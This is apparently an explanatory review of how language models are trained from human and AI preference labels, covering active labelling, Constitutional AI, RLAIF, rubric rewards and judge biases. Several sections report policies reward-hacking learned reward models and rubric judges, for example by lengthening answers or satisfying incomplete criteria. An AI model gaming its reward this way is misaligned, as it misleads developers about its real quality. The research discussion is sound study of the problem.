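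One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. Among the sixteen responses, the predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral", where a person's choice would settle whether the comment was positive or neutral.

This system adjusts both models after every 64 comparisons, instead of retraining them after every 25,600 as in the periodic scheme, so people always judge responses from a nearly current policy. Its KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of the policy's recent versions instead of the fixed reference policy.

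Earlier methods with continual updates tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for each response. The signal is normally the response's predicted chance of being preferred to the other response in the pair, minus one half. If one response has an 80% chance, the two signals are +0.3 and −0.3. A constant of 0.05 changes them to +0.35 and −0.25. The researchers show that the nudge works but don't explain why.

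### Where the tenfold gain came from

The system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured both win rates against the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts. They say earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times.

They also tested simpler versions:

- **Random pairs:** continual updates with two randomly chosen responses per prompt also did much better than offline RLHF, but choosing the pair by its uncertainty did better still.
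- **No reward model:** training the policy directly on the choices gave only some improvement over offline RLHF.
- **No nudge:** performance collapsed partway through. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but produced a worse policy.
- **A larger final network:** this didn't help the versions that chose pairs at random, so extra network capacity alone doesn't explain the gain.

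Choosing the pairs clearly helped, but the tenfold gain came from the whole system. Asghari and colleagues don't report how much the choice of pairs contributed.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied all of these labels and also determined the win rates. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy, but the noise followed exactly the formula that the system assumes. The team used a reward model much larger than the policy so that the simulated preferences would be complex, like people's.

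The paper's most striking claim is that a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. The offline results stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends them by a factor of 5,000. It is also very sensitive to how fast each curve rises. Gains of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new system as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levelled off earlier, no number of labels would let it catch up.

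### Generating less familiar responses

Asghari and colleagues choose among responses that the policy already gives, but other exploration methods also change what the policy gives. DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), represents each pair of responses as a list of numerical features and records which features past comparisons covered. It then adds a bonus to the DPO objective for responses with features that past comparisons covered poorly. In the simplest case, the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of relevant comparisons, so after 100 comparisons it is about a tenth of what it was after one.

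They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels. On held-out prompts like those used in training, DEPO's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a different model judged, DEPO scored 41.6% and online DPO scored 36.1%. The 2025 method of Chen and colleagues, which matches opponents more closely, scored between the two on both tests, at 73.2% and 40.1%.

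More exploration isn't always better. Doubling the weight on DEPO's exploration bonus cut its win rate on a set of general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below online DPO's 91.2%. All the methods trained for the same number of rounds, so the results show that DEPO can produce a better policy from a similar amount of feedback, but they don't measure how many labels it would save. Exploration can also fail altogether, as in the three-answer case Li and Yan constructed.

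### Letting a model label first

Another way to save human labels is to have an AI judge label everything and ask people to check the likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in rounds:

1. GPT-4o compares the responses in every pair, and a reward model trains on its choices.
2. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. A large lead for GPT-4o's choice suggests that the label fits the general pattern, and a small or negative lead suggests a mistake.
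3. If the reward model strongly favours the other response, a program reverses the label without asking anyone. People judge the pairs that are doubtful but less clear-cut.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that fitted best. The process then returns to step 2.

The rounds use a random quarter of the dataset, and people judge 4% of that quarter each time. The final reward model then relabels the whole dataset for DPO. The team tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, using human labels for 6% and 7% of the pairs, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 labels. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 74.7% of the time on dialogue and 78.8% on summaries, while the reward model reached 89.6% and 88.0%.

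The table shows how often the trained policies beat the model they started from, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and the same number of human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used edited human labels in the experiment where it appears to beat complete human labelling with a small fraction of the work. Before starting, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that contradicted its scores, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The team then treated the edited labels as the correct answers throughout, and used them in place of a person's judgement whenever the method called for one.

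The researchers edited the labels because both datasets contain many labelling mistakes. Policies trained on the edited labels also did better than those trained on the originals, by 4.7 points on dialogue and 0.8 on summaries. But the editing removed the choices that are hardest for a reward model to predict, which makes the task easier for a method built around a reward model. It also required every human label in the dataset. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a new project could succeed with only 6% or 7% of the labels.

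Choosing the right pairs was also not enough by itself. In a dialogue test that started with labels from a weaker AI judge, RLTHF reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. When it did not repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8%, barely above the 75.0% it started from.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

A routing system makes a similar decision for each comparison as it arrives. A fast judge handles the pairs it can predict confidently and passes the rest to a more reliable one. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and added a measure of how far a new pair lies from that data. They sent pairs above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower AI judge.

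On the original RewardBench, the reward model was right on 87.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 90.6%, about two thirds of the possible gain, while sending the same number at random raised it to 88.2%. The benefit for a trained policy was smaller. With about 18% of comparisons routed by uncertainty, the policy scored 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult open-ended prompts, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing. No person judged the routed pairs, but the researchers suggest that a router could send the most uncertain ones to people.

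An AI judge can do the same if it is allowed to abstain. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) sets a confidence threshold so that, with high probability, the judge's accepted verdicts agree with most people at a chosen rate. An unsure judge can pass the pair to a stronger judge. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate in a similar way and measures confidence by showing the judge each pair in both orders, which reduces the effect of position.

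Suppose the limit on errors among accepted pairs is 10% and the judge accepts 70% of pairs. People then label the remaining 30%, and the judge mislabels at most about 7% of all pairs. Setting the threshold takes human labels too. Even if the judge matched people on every pair checked, it would take 29 pairs to show with 95% confidence that it agrees with people at least 90% of the time. SCOPE's guarantee also requires new pairs to resemble those used to set the threshold, and they may stop doing so as training changes the policy.

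### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active labelling on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The prompts covered helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, and the labels came from several reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Active labelling gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that a modern model's fresh responses are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

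The selection rule may be part of the problem. It picked the prompts with the most unpredictable responses, and then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. The model predicts the outcomes of those pairs most confidently, so the rule is close to the opposite of the one Asghari and colleagues used. The extra time would also matter less if people supplied the labels, because a project would have to wait for the labels anyway.

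Active labelling did have one benefit in these tests. When Gemma-2B trained on randomly chosen pairs for harmlessness, some runs collapsed, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one of the reward models. With active labelling, its accuracy stayed about the same. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that many methods for choosing which responses people judge borrow criteria from general experimental design that don't suit preference labels. Their two methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

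### Harder questions for people

Asghari, Zhang and Oh and their colleagues all used models as labellers, and RLTHF looked up recorded choices, so none of these experiments shows how people respond when an algorithm picks the questions. A simulated labeller applies one fixed reward function, whereas people can get tired or misread a long answer. Repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people are also less consistent on close comparisons.

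Active labelling may send people more of these difficult cases. In the routing experiment on RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1 took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long on uncertain pairs as on the same number of random ones. If people slowed down as much, a tenfold saving in labels would become a six- to eightfold saving in working time. Extra mistakes on difficult pairs could reduce the gain further.

### Confident mistakes

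Active labelling is weakest where a reward model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. In the four-answer example, suppose an active system's 100 small networks all give the worthless answer D the same high score. Because they all predict that D will win, the system selects other pairs for people to judge and never tests D. Labels on random pairs of the trained policy's responses would quickly expose the reward model's mistake about D.

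Real reward models do share mistakes like this. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined five ways policies exploited groups of reward models. Every model in the group rated the exploit as an improvement. One result was that responses doubled in length. The paper's explanation is that such groups estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. It warns that epistemic neural networks, which Asghari and colleagues use, may fail in the same way. The 100 networks used by Asghari and colleagues also share one underlying language model.

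This may explain an early negative result. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using disagreement between reward models to choose what people label was no better than choosing at random. The disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors. They attributed this partly to all the models having started from the same language model.

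The DeepMind results are some evidence that the problem is manageable. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the final policy, so a policy that exploited confident mistakes in the learned reward model would have lost comparisons. Updating after every 64 labels may have helped by giving the policy little time to move far from labelled responses. A better starting point for the reward model may also help. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards, which most earlier studies had not done.

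Measuring distance from the training data, as in the routing experiment, can flag an unfamiliar response even when the prediction is confident. It can't find mistakes about familiar responses, such as a preference for length that is already in the labels.

A simple safeguard is to choose some of the pairs at random. Labels on these pairs can reveal mistakes that no uncertainty estimate detects. They are also needed to measure how good the policy is, because actively chosen pairs are not a representative sample of its responses.

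## Replacing human labels with AI feedback

Most of the recent experiments on active labelling used a model in place of human labellers because it was cheaper. Developers can do the same in real training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge compares responses, and its judgments either train a reward model or serve as the reward directly.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, made the first attempt at this. The team, at Anthropic, wanted a harmless assistant without collecting any human labels about harm. They instead wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One tells the judge to prefer whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The method works as follows:

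1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The same model criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. This happens four times.
3. A pretrained model learns from the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both with one of the principles, and its probabilities of choosing each answer become the label.
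5. A reward model trains on these labels, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the labels.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. But the test favoured the AI labels, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The workers who supplied the older training labels were not told to do this, and their labels probably rewarded evasion. Part of the gain therefore came from better instructions. Those instructions are easier to change with AI feedback, which only requires editing a principle and running the judge again, whereas human labels would have to be bought again.

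The AI labels didn't prevent overoptimization. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### The first direct comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared AI labels with human labels for the same responses, which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. A large PaLM 2 model relabelled three human preference datasets. For summaries and helpful dialogue, it wrote out its reasoning before labelling. For each pair of responses, the researchers used the model's probabilities of answering "1" or "2" as the label, averaged over both orders. They trained one policy with the human labels and another with the AI labels, using the smallest PaLM 2 model for both, and asked people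 to judge the results.

| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length cuts their win rates to 61% and 59%, but leaves them about equal.

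Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Training on both kinds gave no improvement over training on human labels alone. The AI judge agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison is slightly biased in the AI judge's favour, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been very confident.

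The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately, by 8 points on helpful dialogue, but the policies were equally good. This is another case where a reward model's accuracy does little to predict the quality of the policy it produces. The policies were small and the tasks fairly easy, but people made the final judgments, which is rare in later studies of AI feedback.

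### Scoring against written criteria

AI judges now do more than choose between two responses. Lambert explains that the same tools later made it possible to train on rubric scores for tasks without checkable answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that developers also combine rubrics with verifiable rewards, because checking the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it.

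In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question in medicine or science. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each one, and the reward is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. If an answer gives the correct dose of a medicine (essential) and avoids dangerous advice (pitfall), but omits a side effect (important) and a source (optional), it earns 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. In a second version, which usually worked better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating.

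The team compared several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a test in which physicians wrote the scoring rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations.

| Basis of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

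The AI-written rubrics matched the physicians' rubrics only when the model that wrote them could see a good answer. Expert knowledge was still useful, but an expert could supply it once per question instead of judging every response. The same model, GPT-4o mini, scored the responses in training and in the final test, which is a weakness of the experiment.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains longer against such a judge. Both teams work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud's team had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In a typical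 mistake, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

The stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the three leading models compared responses using the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

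In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. HealthBench's own rubrics have a milder form of this imbalance, so part of the improvement Gunjal and colleagues measured may come from longer, more complete answers. But their policies also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where longer, more complete answers wouldn't help.

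Other teams found similar problems. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes poor responses that earn full marks because an AI-written rubric omits something essential. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that policies exploited fixed rubrics and proposes changing the rubric reward during training.

### Human work behind the AI labels

AI feedback moves human judgment to other parts of the process, the first of which is writing the principles or rubrics. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles ad hoc and recommended that a wider group of people develop later versions.

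The judge's own training is another source of human labels. The model that criticised and rewrote answers for Constitutional AI had learned to be helpful from them. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest by imitating examples.

The most direct use of human labels is to check the judge and the finished policy. Anthropic's crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the models in *Constitutional AI*. Lee and colleagues collected about 18,000 ratings, and also used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task to choose the judge's prompt. Without those labels, they wouldn't have known that adding eight worked examples to the prompt, which most engineers would have expected to help, cut the judge's agreement with people on summaries from 77% to 70%.

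### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels. A developer with a fixed budget can afford far more AI labels than human labels, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two on that basis in *Human or Synthetic?* They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), first on the preferred responses and then on the preference pairs with DPO.

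To make each synthetic example, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a random persona, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and produced two candidate responses. A 32-billion-parameter judge compared them 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. At commercial computing prices, this cost $0.0102 per helpfulness example and $0.0194 per summary.

The team priced human examples at $1.30, based on an earlier Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Those workers tried to provoke harmful answers and then rated their own success, so the figure is only a rough guide to the price of a comparison. Using any price from $1.00 to $1.60 made little difference to the conclusions.

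| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Gains then levelled off, and more data could even make a model worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate against the reference answers had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that later examples added little new information because they all came from one small generator and one judge.

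Human data showed the opposite pattern. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, barely improved with budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen surpassed their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, while its best with synthetic data was 72%. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 examples of human data, and reached only 53% with 12,000, which would cost $15,600.

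Much of the early advantage of synthetic data comes from quantity, since $100 buys about as many synthetic helpfulness examples as $13,000 buys human ones. But quantity doesn't explain all of it, because Qwen's 12,000 human summaries did worse than roughly 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic examples, which cost a few hundred dollars.

Combining the two sources didn't help either. The team spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. Because synthetic examples are cheap, even the 99% mixture for helpfulness contained more synthetic examples than human ones. On summaries, Llama scored between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, below the best result from either source alone. No mixture had a better average score than the better single source for any model or task. But the researchers only pooled the examples, and didn't use the human labels to correct the AI ones, as debiased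 DPO does, or to cover cases that the AI judge found difficult.

Some human data was much worse than synthetic data. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset did worse than untrained ones. This dataset infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, which people may upvote for being funny, whereas HelpSteer3's labellers compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines. Basing a dataset on human judgments therefore guarantees very little about its quality.

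### The judge that scored the study

An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, determined all of these win rates. To check its verdicts, two of the researchers each judged 50 of the same comparisons per task, and a second AI judge evaluated a larger set.

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |
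| The judge and a second AI judge | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. But the test used only 50 comparisons, so each agreement rate involving a person has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. The test also doesn't show whether the judge's disagreements with people favoured one kind of training data. On summaries, the judge disagreed with the two people on 22% and 34% of comparisons. If enough of those disagreements favoured models trained on synthetic data, they could account for Llama's entire 13-point gap.

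The summary result calls for caution because the judge's instructions put conciseness and correct format ahead of coverage. Models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter summaries, averaging 92 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 213 for those trained on human data. People may well prefer shorter summaries, but the result depends partly on that instruction. The helpfulness result is less open to this objection, because models trained on synthetic data also wrote shorter answers there, and AI judges usually favour longer ones. A few hundred human verdicts on each policy would have allowed a statistical correction of the win rates.

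### Which biases judges have

As with faulty verifiers, a judge's errors do most harm when they follow a pattern that a policy can learn. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise

and describes reward hacking as training that increases the bias term instead of the true reward.

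Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 such biases in 18 judges. They started with pairs of responses that people had compared. For most of the biases, they edited the worse response to make it more appealing without making it better, for example by adding a citation, confident wording or attractive formatting. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows the results for six of the judges.

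| Judge | Accuracy before the edits | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% |

More accurate judges are usually less biased, but not always. The third judge in the table, a reward model, is about as accurate as the two above it, yet its verdicts changed about twice as often. Its figure covers only nine of the twelve biases because the other three don't apply to reward models. Length, position and attractive formatting were the most persistent problems overall.

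The last column overstates the bias of the best judges, because some verdicts would change after any edit. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The strongest judges in the study date from 2025, so current models may do better.

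*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found less bias in stronger judges. Swapping the order of two responses changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 12% to 15% of those of the much stronger MiniMax models. Adding meaningless padding changed 55% of the small model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to be less sensitive to order (a correlation of −0.96), though all the comparisons came from one deliberately tricky test.

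Asking the same judge several times barely helps, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On that test, the small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority vote of five. Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

### Rewards without any preference labels

Some methods use no preference labels, human or AI. To see how each method handles a confident mistake, suppose a model always gives one of two answers to a factual question, the wrong one 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time.

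The simplest method is to have the model grade its own responses. Lee and colleagues asked a small PaLM 2 model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and used the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave each score, as the reward. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. Because the reward comes from the model's own ratings, it can help when the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. If the model also rates the wrong answer in the example higher, training makes that answer more common.

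A second approach takes a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise, so the reward measures consistency. In the example, the wrong answer nearly always wins a large vote, so training raises its share from 60% towards 100%. If the right answer had started at 60% instead, the same training would make the model almost always right. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) reports that such methods work in their intended settings, mostly mathematics and code. They don't apply to advice or essays, where no two responses are the same.

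A third kind of reward is the model's confidence. A method called RENT rewards low entropy, which means the model puts most of the probability on a few possible next words. This works for any kind of text but measures only how confident the model is. In the example, the model could become fully confident in either answer, and training usually strengthens whichever answer is already more common.

Gorbett and Shirazi instead use the probabilities of a second model. Their reward, based on cross-model entropy, is higher when the second model finds each word of a response more predictable. The two models may have different blind spots, so the second can sometimes correct the first. A simplified version, which rewards the logarithm of the whole response's probability with a KL penalty at β = 1, makes the logic clear. By the formula for the best policy, training then multiplies the two models' probabilities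 for each response and rescales them:

- If the second model gives the wrong answer a probability of 20%, the trained policy gives it 27% of the time, down from 60%.
- If the second model gives it 70%, the trained policy gives it 78% of the time.
- If the second model is a frozen copy of the first, the trained policy gives it 69% of the time.

In the experiments, six small models were trained on prompts alone, with rewards from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each trained model beat its starting version, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%. The table compares the method with RENT on three of the six models.

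| Model trained | Cross-model entropy against the starting model | RENT against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% | 51.7% |

The gains were small for models that had already learned to follow instructions. The RENT figures also call for caution because the researchers say in their limitations section that they did not run RENT directly. In another test, a second model with random weights still produced a policy that won 55.8% of the time, so part of the improvement did not come from judging quality.

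The paper also describes the method as matching DPO trained on preference labels. In a direct comparison, the method won 44% of the time, so DPO was somewhat better, although the two policies did about equally well against a third model. Language models judged all of these comparisons. Longer training could also push the policy towards bland text that the second model can easily predict. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they didn't test long runs.

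### The case for dispensing with human labels

The case for replacing most human training labels doesn't require AI judges to be perfect, because human labels aren't perfect either. In 2023, people rated models trained on AI labels as highly as models trained on human labels on two tasks, and higher on a third. Today's AI judges are far stronger, and stronger judges tend to have fewer biases. Human labels have since gone from about 10 times the price of AI labels to about 130 times for helpfulness examples, at least by the estimates in these two studies.

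AI labels are also easier to revise. If developers find that their labels reward evasive answers, they can rewrite a principle and relabel everything in days. They can also have an AI judge score new responses throughout training, so they don't rely on a fixed set of labels that goes out of date. Lee and colleagues trained one policy directly on an AI judge's scores and another with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's labels. People preferred the first policy's summaries 60% of the time.

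When labellers only apply standards the designers have already chosen, an equally accurate AI judge can replace them. Experts can then write reference answers and correct rubrics, since an hour of that work affects many more responses than an hour of labelling.

### The case for keeping them

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence against relying on AI feedback alone. The same three leading models produced opposite ratings of the same policies, depending on whether they used the rubric. A team that looked only at rubric scores would have concluded that training was going well. AI judges also exposed the problem, so the experiment doesn't prove that only people could have found it. But when two AI evaluations disagree this sharply, developers need other evidence to decide which one reflects what people want.

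More AI judges may not supply that evidence, because their errors overlap. Rewards that a model generates from its own answers are even weaker evidence, since they don't distinguish a confident mistake from a correct answer. In the fixed-budget study, synthetic examples stopped helping after a few hundred dollars, while human examples were still improving the models at $13,000. A stronger generator or judge might raise the limit for synthetic examples, but the study didn't test one.

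Lee and colleagues, whose results did most to establish AI feedback, still recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. And when labels are meant to give the public a say in how a system behaves, an AI judge doesn't gain people's authority by accurately predicting their choices.

Checking a policy takes far fewer human labels than training one. With 1,000 human comparisons, at $1.30 each, a win rate can be measured to within about three percentage points. Experts charge more, and the check must be repeated whenever the policy changes substantially.
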